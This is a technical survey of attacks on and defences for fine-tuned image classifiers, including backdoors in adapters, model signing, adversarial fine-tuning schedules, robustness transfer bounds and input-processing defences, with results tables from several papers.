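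Add-ons to a pretrained model can also carry backdoors. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) describes attacks hidden in adapters and visual prompts for transformers. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) considers a training provider who leaves CLIP's encoders untouched and puts the backdoor in the small network that generates its prompts. Scanning only the encoders would miss this backdoor, so a developer needs to check every downloaded component.

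### Checking downloaded weights

File integrity is the easiest thing to check. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool for signing and verifying models of any format or size. Verification can catch a file that someone has altered or replaced after signing. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* reports that this kind of attack has already happened. Verification confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, so a backdoored model signed by a dishonest publisher would pass.

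Google (2023) recommends SLSA, a standard for provenance records, which describe how a publisher built a file and from which inputs. These records help a user decide whether to trust the source, but a complete list of training data does not show that the data is clean. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

Reese and colleagues found that one way of detecting backdoors, statistical analysis of the weights, was fast and worked best on small models when the tester had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to reconstruct a trigger, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computing. Natural trojans complicate both methods, since a suspicious pattern may not be deliberate.

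Poison-then-Hide evaded two published inversion methods. Neural Cleanse flagged none of five concealed models and one of five fine-tuned ones, and its top five candidate target classes for that model did not include the real one. DECREE, designed for pre-trained encoders, flagged none of the ten. An adapted version of CLIP-Inspector flagged all five tampered CLIP models and reduced the attack's success rate to 2.15% with 95.07% clean accuracy, but it works only on CLIP. These samples are too small to give reliable detection rates.

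Other tools inspect each image as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes a detector that needs no extra data or training, and *DEFUSE* (2026) reconstructs an image from its features and checks whether the reconstruction matches the original in meaning. Jin and colleagues tested neither, but they did test DeDe, an earlier input filter, which rejected 79% to 89% of clean images.

Removing a backdoor is harder to verify than it looks. Jin and colleagues applied two removal methods to their fine-tuned satellite and aerial model, then trained it further on clean data:

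| Removal method | Success after removal | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, with a clean reference model | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, with a pruned copy as reference | 2.89% | 25.06% |

MIMIC trains a replacement model to imitate the useful features of a reference model. It worked best with a clean reference model, but a developer who has one could usually fine-tune that instead. Developers should repeat any backdoor test after each new round of training.

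## Starting from a robust pre-trained model

Fine-tuned models can inherit weaknesses from public weights, and they can sometimes inherit resistance too if the starting network was adversarially trained. How much resistance carries over depends on the adaptation method and on how closely the target images resemble the pre-training images.

### A bound for linear probing

Linear probing is the easiest case to analyse because the feature extractor stays exactly as downloaded. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the damage an attack can do to such a classifier is limited by how far the attack can move the features. For each image x, they take the largest distance that any perturbation δ within the budget can move the features T(x), then average over n images:

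A = (1/n) Σᵢ max ‖T(xᵢ + δ) − T(xᵢ)‖

They call A the adversarial sensitivity score. The bound is

average rise in loss under attack ≤ C · L · A

As in the earlier drift bound, L is the largest row norm of the classification layer's weight matrix. C is the most the loss can change when no class score changes by more than 1, which is 2 for cross-entropy.

The proof extends the argument behind the drift bound. If an attack moves an image's features by a distance a, the gap between any two class scores changes by at most 2 · L · a. Cross-entropy depends only on these gaps, so it rises by at most 2 · L · a too.

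The result rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier has a single linear layer after the features. A developer who adds three new layers needs a different bound.
- The loss has a finite C. Cross-entropy qualifies, and so does the distance between predicted and true values in a regression task.
- A describes the features of the finished classifier. After linear probing these are still the public model's features, so a tester can estimate A in advance. Full fine-tuning changes them.

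This version covers only the images used to compute A. To extend it to new images, Nern and colleagues also assume that all the images come independently from the same source and that the loss never exceeds C₂. With probability 1 − ρ, the bound then holds with an extra term, C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), which is about 0.14 when C₂ = 10, n = 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05.

For example, suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, and each class score is one of the features, so L = 1. An image with features (2, 1) has scores of 2 and 1 and a loss of 0.31. If an attack can move the features by at most 0.5, the bound says the loss can rise by at most 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. The most damaging move lowers the first feature and raises the second by 0.35 each. The scores become 1.65 and 1.35, and the loss rises by 0.24, about a quarter of the bound.

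A second theorem concerns the predicted label. If S_y is the score of the predicted class and W_y its row of weights, the label cannot change as long as

a ≤ min over other classes j of (S_y − S_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

In the example, the right-hand side is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a movement of 0.5 is safe. The earlier rule, margin divided by 2L, guarantees safety only up to 0.5. Both theorems also cover attacks computed from the public weights, because they hold for every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker found it.

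### How tight the bound is

Nern and colleagues tested the theorems on two adversarially trained networks, one pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They trained linear probes on CIFAR-10, on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and on photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1/255 for the ImageNet one. The bound in the table is 2 · L · A, calculated from their figures.

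| Pre-training → target | Feature movement A | Rise in loss | Bound on the rise | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the label condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → clothing | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19.4 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → scenes | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 59.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
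| ImageNet → clothing | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet → scenes | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound held in every case, but it was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so a bound that allows a rise of 8.6 does not rule out complete failure on CIFAR-10. The label condition is more informative, though it also misses many images that withstood the attack.

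As tested, the condition also does not certify robustness, because the theorem needs the largest possible feature movement and Nern and colleagues estimated it with 20-step PGD. PGD may have missed larger movements, so some images that appeared to meet the condition may not have. Every image that appeared to meet it withstood the PGD attack on the classifier, but a stronger attack might have fooled some of them.

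Feature movement is more useful as a warning sign. For the ImageNet network, A was 1.27 on ImageNet photographs. It roughly doubled on scenes, where the linear probe was robust, but was 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on clothing, where robust accuracy was low or zero. Nern and colleagues attribute the increase to the difference between ImageNet photographs and small images enlarged to 256 × 256. A tester can estimate A from unlabelled target images before training anything, but it predicts robustness only roughly. For the CIFAR-100 network, A was twice as high on clothing as on scenes, yet robust accuracy was almost the same.

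The bound also suggests keeping the new layer's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights on CIFAR-10, L fell from 4.4 to 2.1 for the CIFAR-100 network, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The smaller rise in loss does not necessarily mean that the attack fooled the network on fewer images, because halving every class score changes the loss without changing any prediction. The comparison therefore needs robust accuracy as well.

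These networks were all adversarially trained, so the table does not show how much an ordinary one would have lost. Nern and colleagues made that comparison in a smaller experiment. They trained the same small network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes, once normally and once adversarially, then used linear probes to estimate orientation, size and position. At a budget of 16/255, A was 23.80 for the ordinary network and 2.29 for the adversarially trained one. The rise in error, divided by the size of the new layer's weights, was 1.20 to 3.32 for the ordinary network and 0.02 to 0.10 for the adversarially trained one. Robustness therefore carried over to tasks the network had not trained on, though the experiment used only very simple images.

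### What full fine-tuning does to robustness

If full fine-tuning can remove inherited weaknesses, it may remove inherited robustness too. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) argues that updating the whole network can erase the robust features it learned on ImageNet. Its evidence concerns image corruptions, such as noise and blur, not deliberate attacks.

Nern and colleagues studied the question using adversarial examples. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD. For the last column, they trained a linear probe and then updated every layer. All fine-tuning used ordinary images.

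| Pre-training → target | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 70.9% → 42.2% | 94.2% → 3.9% | 93.9% → 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → clothing | 84% → 56.2% | 95.1% → 40% | 95% → 36% |
| CIFAR-100 → scenes | 78.5% → 56.8% | 90.1% → 7.5% | 89.2% → 27.1% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 15.8% | 98.6% → 38.4% | 98.5% → 44.5% |
| ImageNet → clothing | 87.2% → 0% | 95.7% → 63.5% | 95.6% → 73.9% |
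| ImageNet → scenes | 91.2% → 85.3% | 93.9% → 85.8% | 93.9% → 85.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-100 network's clean accuracy but destroyed most of its robustness on CIFAR-10 and scenes. It made the ImageNet network more robust on CIFAR-10 and clothing. On CIFAR-10, where the CIFAR-100 network lost robustness, full fine-tuning raised its feature movement A from 0.98 to 8.93. On clothing, where the ImageNet network gained robustness, it lowered A from 53.2 to 9.0. The ImageNet network's original features had been highly unstable on the clothing images.

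The absolute accuracies in the two halves of the table are not comparable because the first half used a perturbation budget eight times as large. The fully fine-tuned ImageNet models might have done no better at 8/255. The gains in the second half also may not be inherited robustness, because the comparison did not include an ordinary ImageNet network, which might also have kept some accuracy at 1/255 after the same fine-tuning.

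Çağatan and colleagues found a similar contrast in models without adversarial training. The models' robustness rankings against individually computed attacks persisted after linear probing but not after full fine-tuning.

### Clean accuracy is a separate benefit

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied whether adversarial pre-training improves clean accuracy on the target task. They compared the best robust model with the best ordinary one on 12 image-classification datasets, averaging over ten runs.

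With linear probing, the robust models had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets, though the differences on some, such as flowers and pets, were very small. On CIFAR-10, the robust model reached 95.50% and the ordinary one reached 81.29%. After full fine-tuning, the robust models were significantly more accurate on eight datasets and about equal on the other four.

This is surprising because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet. For one architecture, it cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%, yet accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 rose from 96.08% to 97.27%. Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer separately. Among robust models trained with the same budget, those that were more accurate on ImageNet also transferred better.

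The best pre-training budget varied with the target dataset. It was an L2 distance of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues think that fine detail explains the difference. If two classes differ only by 0.1 in the brightness of one pixel, a network trained to ignore changes of that size would learn to ignore the only useful clue. When the researchers removed fine detail by shrinking all the images to 32 × 32 and enlarging them again, the other datasets behaved much like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

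A developer can therefore gain clean accuracy but little protection from a robust pre-trained model. Training with small perturbations suited detailed photographs, but those perturbations may have been too small to make the model resist a realistic attack.

### Adversarial training before and during transfer

Zhang and colleagues directly measured robust accuracy after transfer. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 during ImageNet pre-training, during fine-tuning, or at both stages. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, for three of their seven datasets.

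| Method | Pets | Cars | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no defence | 60.62% → 40.23% | 74.54% → 53.61% | 95.44% → 57.33% |
| Ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning | 89.78% → 15.70% | 81.25% → 18.57% | 95.54% → 1.34% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 86.02% → 75.44% | 61.87% → 45.49% | 95.78% → 66.10% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 40.28% → 31.56% | 70.38% → 44.04% | 80.68% → 74.53% |
| Adversarial training at both stages | 71.52% → 64.49% | 65.39% → 59.02% | 90.88% → 86.93% |
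| Zhang and colleagues' method | 86.48% → 77.73% | 64.83% → 53.46% | 95.62% → 88.63% |

Adversarial pre-training alone greatly improved robust accuracy, even though ordinary fine-tuning followed. It lowered clean accuracy by less than 4 percentage points on Pets but by much more on Cars, where every defence reduced clean accuracy from 81.25% to between 61.87% and 70.38%.

Salman and colleagues saw no such loss on Cars. Their best robust and ordinary models both reached 91.37% accuracy after full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues had searched for the best architecture and pre-training budget for each dataset, while Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 throughout. The car classes differ in small details, so a pre-training budget that was too large could explain part of the loss.

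Zhang and colleagues' own method starts from an adversarially pre-trained network and adds a penalty during fine-tuning. The penalty measures how steeply the features change around each training image:

steepness = average of max ‖T(x) − T(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

Here x′ is an altered image within the budget. The steepness is similar to A, but it sums the changes in all the features and divides by the size of the perturbation. On images of letters, the steepness was 367.4 for a network trained on ImageNet and 32.9 for one trained on letters. As in the clothing experiment, the features were much less stable on images unlike those the network had trained on.

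The penalty gave the highest robust accuracy on five of the seven datasets. Adversarial training at both stages did better on Cars and Food.

All these figures are for a very small budget of 0.5, presumably meaning 0.5/255, which is one-sixteenth of 8/255. The small budget may explain why robustness remained after full fine-tuning here but mostly disappeared from Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network at 8/255.

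The attack used in the evaluation is a second reason for caution. On Cars, the undefended model trained from scratch matched the robust accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' method and had higher clean accuracy than any defended model. But its apparent robustness disappeared under AutoAttack. The defence table has no AutoAttack results, so it is unclear how much robust accuracy the defended models would lose under that attack.

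### Training only an input pattern

Visual prompting changes even less of the pre-trained model than linear probing. The developer freezes the whole network, including its original classification layer, and trains a pattern of pixel values to combine with every input image. A mapping then assigns an ImageNet class to each target class, so an output of "goldfish" might mean "forest".

In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robust network stays robust when a developer adapts it through visual prompting. They used adversarially trained ImageNet networks, eight target datasets and two kinds of mapping, one random and one updated during training to follow the network's predictions. Classifiers built on ordinary networks showed no robustness to FGSM, while those built on robust networks showed some.

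Li and colleagues report robustness as the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack. Multiplying this by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy over all test images. The table shows results on five datasets for a robust ResNet-50 with the updated mapping.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Correct images that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, 10 classes | 58.12% | 47.32% | 27.5% |
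| House numbers, 10 classes | 33.85% | 52.76% | 17.9% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 17.64% | 74.42% | 13.1% |
| Pets, 37 classes | 27.15% | 38.53% | 10.5% |
| Cars, 196 classes | 1.68% | 24.44% | 0.4% |

Traffic signs have the highest survival rate of the five, but the classifier's clean accuracy on them is less than 20%, compared with 53.94% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Cars, the robust model did little better than guessing even without an attack.

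The researchers tried to recover some accuracy by merging ImageNet classes into groups and keeping only the highest score in each. On Pets, this raised clean accuracy to 33.74% and left the survival rate almost unchanged at 38.15%, so robust accuracy rose to about 12.9%. Adversarially training the input pattern as well took about six times as long and did not improve robustness on Pets.

The study supports the claim that some robustness carries over, but it cannot show how much, because FGSM takes only one step and the paper gives no perturbation budget. The robust networks were trained to resist attacks on ImageNet photographs, which look very different from an image of a house number combined with a trained pattern. Nern and colleagues' results suggest that features may be much less stable on such combined images, and a stronger attack could exploit that instability.

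### Available models and their cost

Developers can download adversarially trained networks instead of doing robust pre-training themselves. Nern and colleagues took both of their networks from RobustBench. The CIFAR-100 network has about 46 million parameters and the ImageNet network about 66 million. Salman and colleagues also released their models.

Developers need much more computing power if no adversarially trained version of their chosen network exists and they have to train one themselves. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that computing ten-step attacks during training makes fine-tuning take about ten times as much computation, and the same reasoning applies to pre-training. Salman and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their widest network at every perturbation budget they wanted to test.

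*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* describes adversarially training a robust source model as prohibitively expensive for large vision-language models. Adversarial examples made for one version of CLIP often fail on another, so the paper proposes a cheaper method that trains the first version to copy the second version's predictions on those examples. Copying alone lowered clean accuracy on food photographs from 75% to 61%, so the full method adds steps to preserve accuracy. Any robustness gained this way comes from new training rather than inherited weights.

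Robust pre-training may matter less to developers who have the resources for adversarial fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 pre-trained networks after adversarially fine-tuning each one on six small datasets. Robust pre-training was clearly best when fine-tuning resources were limited. When the researchers updated all the layers for 50 epochs, ordinary supervised pre-training gave the best results, and robust pre-training had limited benefits for larger networks. Only five networks had robust pre-training, compared with 20 with ordinary supervised pre-training, so testing other robust networks might change the ranking.

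## Training the fine-tuned model to resist attack

A developer can also defend a classifier during fine-tuning or at deployment. The available methods address different attackers:

| Approach | What it changes | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | The weights, through training on adversarial examples | Any attack within the training budget, even one that uses the model's own gradients |
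| Moving away from the pre-trained model | The features, so that they no longer match the public ones | Attacks computed from the public weights |
| Processing the input | The image, before the model receives it | Perturbations that the processing destroys |
| Combining models | The number of models that must agree | Perturbations that fool only some of them |

### Adversarial fine-tuning step by step

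Adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training on the target dataset, starting from pre-trained weights. The developer does the following:

1. Load the pre-trained weights and add a new classification layer.
2. Take a batch of target images and run PGD on each, using the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
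5. Repeat with the next batch. The perturbations have to be new each time, because the old ones fit a model that no longer exists.

Step 2 takes most of the time. Seven-step PGD needs seven passes through the network before the one that updates the weights, so training should take about eight times as long. Zhao and Bagchi found that it took about six times as long for full fine-tuning of a Swin transformer, 13.50 hours against 2.26. The attack passes are probably faster because they need no gradients for the weights. Freezing layers saves little time because the attack must still run through the whole network. Adversarial linear probing took 11.98 hours.

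Robust accuracy gained this way also holds against an attacker who has only the public weights, because it covers every perturbation within the budget.

### When the starting weights are not robust

Most public models have had no adversarial training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned such models. Clean accuracy was often far lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, which they call suboptimal transfer. Across two transformers and five datasets, training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. In the worst cases the model hardly learned the task. A Swin transformer trained at 4/255 to recognise 100 aircraft types reached only 7.7% clean accuracy.

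The researchers traced the problem to the start of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. At 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech256 (varied objects), epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Final accuracy was worse when the delay was longer. The delay probably occurs because an attack can move an ordinary network's features so far that they give the new classification layer almost no information about the image's class.

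Their remedy is to raise the budget gradually. At epoch t, training uses

- ε(t) = 0 if t < T₁
- ε(t) = ε_goal · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) if T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε(t) = ε_goal if t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 in a run of 50 epochs. The model first learns the task on clean images. The budget then rises linearly from zero at epoch 12 to its full value at epoch 37 and stays there. If the full budget is 4/255, the budget at epoch 20 is 4/255 × 8/25 = 1.28/255.

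The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step attack with the same perturbation budget as in training, both averaged over six pre-trained networks. The attack is AutoAttack's version of PGD, which sets the step size automatically.

| Target dataset | Fixed, 4/255 | Gradual, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Gradual, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% → 3.5% | 69.2% → 29.8% | 2.6% → 1.8% | 64.8% → 20.5% |
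| Cars | 25.7% → 14.2% | 82.4% → 45.3% | 4.7% → 2.5% | 77.3% → 28.5% |
| Birds | 47.2% → 23.6% | 77.4% → 34.6% | 19.5% → 5.3% | 70.2% → 17.4% |
| Dogs | 46.0% → 18.8% | 70.8% → 21.5% | 20.0% → 5.7% | 59.0% → 8.6% |
| Caltech256 | 65.4% → 43.0% | 81.0% → 48.9% | 50.4% → 25.7% | 75.5% → 33.6% |

The gradual budget helped most on aircraft and cars, where the fixed one had failed. It also raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset at both budget sizes. But at 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine combinations, including dogs for all four networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. ImageNet contains those dog breeds, so these networks may have had less to learn at the start.

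Averaged over the five datasets, the gains by architecture at 4/255 were:

| Pre-trained network | Fixed budget | Gradual budget |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.3% → 17.0% | 67.8% → 20.1% |
| ViT | 37.3% → 16.9% | 71.0% → 22.7% |
| Swin | 56.4% → 32.1% | 79.8% → 39.5% |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 61.1% → 37.6% | 84.1% → 45.7% |
| CLIP, ViT version | 12.7% → 5.7% | 73.8% → 39.1% |
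| CLIP, ConvNeXt version | 24.1% → 14.4% | 80.7% → 49.1% |

The two CLIP networks did worst with a fixed budget, but one of them did best of all with a gradual one, so a developer who tried only the fixed budget would have rejected the most promising starting point. ResNet-50 gained 30 points of clean accuracy but only 3 of robust accuracy.

The attack used in these comparisons seems to have been strong enough, because AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the gradually trained Swin models for cars and aircraft by at most 1.2 points more than that attack did.

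Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a measure called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the goal. The gradual method scored highest on this measure every time. However, the measure weights clean accuracy heavily. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the budget grows scores 60%, the same as a model that stays at 60% throughout. An attacker would normally use the full budget, so the second model is safer.

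How the perturbation budget rises during training also affects accuracy. When the budget for Swin on cars jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12, clean accuracy fell to 1.9%. Raising the budget between epochs 5 and 25 gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy, against 84.7% and 43.2% for the recommended schedule. Developers who care most about robust accuracy should probably reach the full budget earlier.

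Fine-tuning from ordinary weights gave lower robust accuracy than fine-tuning from adversarially pre-trained weights, even with a gradual budget. On aircraft at 4/255, an ordinary ConvNeXt with a gradual budget reached 78.4% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy, while an adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt with a fixed budget reached 78.3% and 62.0%. Switching the pre-trained robust network to the gradual budget cut its robust accuracy to 49.7%, so the schedule suits ordinary weights better than robust ones.

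### Training with a single attack step

Adversarial training with FGSM takes two passes per batch, one for the attack and one to update the weights. Seven-step PGD takes eight, so FGSM requires a quarter of the computation. But FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist single-step attacks and loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi observed this in a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch at 8/255.

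It did not happen when they fine-tuned Swin and ViT transformers at 4/255 and 8/255. On Swin, averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, robust accuracy was lower with FGSM training than with PGD training, by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Clean accuracy was higher by 0.35 and 1.21 points. On ViT at 8/255, robust accuracy was 1.85 points lower with FGSM. FGSM training took a quarter of the time, as expected from the number of passes.

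With full fine-tuning, FGSM training began to overfit at a perturbation size of 12/255, and by 16/255 its robust accuracy was 10 points lower than that of PGD training. Linear probing stayed stable up to 32/255, though robust accuracy there was only 5%.

All the fine-tuned transformers started from weights already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The model that collapsed differed from them in architecture and starting weights. The experiment therefore supports single-step training from robust weights, but cannot show that fine-tuning from ordinary weights would be as stable. Zhao and Bagchi report each model's peak robust accuracy on the test images, which slightly overstates the robustness of both methods.

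Their results also suggest that updating every layer often gives worse results when the starting weights are robust. On dog breeds at 8/255, FGSM training of the whole Swin network gave 66.75% clean and 23.82% robust accuracy. Training only the biases (the constants added in each layer) and the new classification layer gave 86.49% and 35.86%. A two-stage method, which adversarially trains the classification layer first and then the whole network, did about as well but took nearly twice as long.

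### Moving the features away from the public model

Wang and colleagues tried to stop feature matching by pushing the fine-tuned model's features away from the public ones. Let T_K(x) and S_K(x) be the outputs of layer K in the public and fine-tuned models. Starting from a finished classifier, they unfroze every layer and retrained it on the same data to

minimise classification loss subject to Σₓ ‖ |W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖₂ > D

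The sum runs over the training images, and D is the smallest distance allowed. |W| weights each feature by the total size of its connections to the next layer, and ∘ multiplies the two lists item by item. The developer raises D until clean accuracy falls too far.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% → 95.69% | 92.6% → 30.87% | 100% → 91.45% |
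| Irises | 88.27% → 91.0% | 100% → 12.6% | 100% → 94.83% |

(The paper gives the iris model's original targeted rate as 100% here and 95.9% elsewhere.)

After retraining, most altered faces no longer passed for the chosen person, but the model still failed to recognise whose faces they were. Retraining would help a door lock, where the threat is impersonation, but would hardly help a watch list, where the attacker only needs to avoid recognition.

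Retraining the face model took two hours instead of several minutes. It also defeated the fingerprinting method for identifying the pre-trained model.

The training objective does not guarantee that the model resists attack. Suppose a developer divides layer K's outputs by ten and multiplies the next layer's weights by ten. Every prediction stays the same and the measured distance becomes large, but two images whose features match in the public model still match in the new one. Training evidently found a more useful solution than this, but a developer would have to run the attack to confirm that, because a large distance is not enough.

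Wang and colleagues see no clear way for an attacker to counter this defense, because the attacker lacks the training data needed to reproduce the fine-tuned model. An attacker could still collect similar images, train several substitute models with the same objective and look for a perturbation that fools them all.

### Two older defences

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) starts from random weights instead of the public ones and trains the network on the target data while encouraging its features to match the public model's. It also randomly drops features and averages the weights from many points in training, which keeps the features from matching too closely.

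The test attack was computed from the public model and drives one feature to an extreme value. The success rates below count only images that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly. All figures are for a ResNet-18, averaged over five datasets.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that also preserves the public features | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
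| From scratch | 67.9% | 5.5% |

After ordinary full fine-tuning, the attack's success rate ranged from 14% on flowers to 89% on dogs, which is further evidence that updating every layer does not reliably protect a model. The stated perturbation budget was 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 102 steps out of 255. Changes that large would normally disrupt any classifier, but the models trained from scratch failed on only 3% to 7% of images, so the actual perturbations were probably much smaller.

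Chin and colleagues found that Renofeation resisted attacks better than three-step adversarial training, under which attacks still succeeded 86% of the time on dog images. They compared the two only on attacks made using the public model, the one kind Renofeation was designed to stop.

A year earlier, *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had proposed checking the classifier's output with a set of small models called differentiators. Each differentiator separates two classes and is heavily pruned (its little-used connections are removed), which makes it unlike the public network. After the main classifier predicts a class, five differentiators chosen at random from those that cover that class check the image. The system rejects the image if any of them gives a different class.

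With five checks, even weak differentiators can catch most attacks. If each one independently flags 40% of adversarial images, the five together reject 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. But if each also independently flags 2% of clean images by mistake, the system rejects about 10% of those. Wu and colleagues report rejecting over 91% of adversarial images on faces and traffic signs, with less than 10% loss of clean accuracy. Storage is a bigger drawback, because covering every pair among 83 faces takes 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 differentiators.

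### Why hiding the link does not make a model robust

Renofeation and the distance method both make the public weights of little use for attacking the fine-tuned model, but neither makes the model less sensitive to small input changes in general.

Suppose retraining reverses the sign of eight of the 16 weights in the 16-pixel toy classifier. In an attack computed from the old weights, the changes to eight pixels now lower the score and the changes to the other eight raise it by the same amount, so the score stays the same. An attacker who has the new weights can still lower the score by 0.50, as before.

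Removing the link to the public model alone can, at best, make a fine-tuned model as robust as an ordinary network trained from scratch, and strong white-box attacks defeat most of those. Wu and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim to defend against an attacker with direct access to the fine-tuned model. Such access is plausible, since researchers have extracted classifiers from phone apps.

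### Changing the image before classification

Processing the input appeals to developers because it requires no retraining. Wang and colleagues tried deleting random pixels, classifying the result three times and taking a majority vote. Deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks on faces to 30.3%, about the same as with the distance method, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 91.4%. They point out that an attacker can include random deletion when computing the attack.

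*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using dithering, a printing technique that rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With levels 0, 0.5 and 1, a value of 0.3 rounds to 0.5, which is 0.2 too high. The standard method subtracts 7/16 of that excess from the next pixel, so a neighbour that was also 0.3 drops to about 0.21 and rounds to 0. This preserves the average brightness but may disrupt the precise pattern of a perturbation.

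The researchers tested the smallest DINOv2 model at a budget of 3/255. One of their attacks, SIA, computes gradients on randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies of the image, so that the perturbation survives processing. The table gives classification accuracy.

| Input processing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blur only | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
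| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |
| Strong denoising with a diffusion model | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% |

Blurring alone provided most of the protection. Adding dithering gained less than half a point under PGD and about 10 points under SIA. In image retrieval under SIA, blurring alone scored 75.0, compared with 71.6 for blurring and dithering together.

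In these tests, the attacker knew the model but not the processing. Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects dithering. Because rounding has no useful gradient, this attacker rounds the image at each step but computes the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. They tried ten versions of this attack, with different numbers of levels, and report that the defence held against the strongest.

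That is better evidence than most input defences offer, but it leaves gaps. The informed attacker imitates the rounding, but the description of the setup does not mention the blur, even though an attacker can compute exact gradients through it. All three basic attacks also rely on gradients, which dithering disrupts. It would be useful to add Square Attack and a budget of 8/255.

### A worked choice for a small team

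A team might want to recognise 102 kinds of flower from 20 training images of each, using one graphics card. If the classifier will run inside a phone app, an attacker may obtain its weights, so the team can't rely on distance from the public model for protection. Adversarial fine-tuning is then the main defence left.

With so few images, the team should start from an adversarially pre-trained network if it can. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a robust Swin on a flower dataset of exactly this size. These are their results at 8/255, using an A100 graphics card:

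| Part trained | Clean accuracy, FGSM | AutoAttack, FGSM | AutoAttack, PGD | Minutes, FGSM | Minutes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 80.87% | 43.7% | 43.1% | 9.8 | 33.9 |
| Classification layer | 80.53% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 6.1 | 30.2 |
| Biases and classification layer | 84.60% | 42.9% | 45.6% | 8.5 | 32.6 |
| Small added layers (adapters) | 81.54% | 45.0% | 44.6% | 16.8 | 66.6 |

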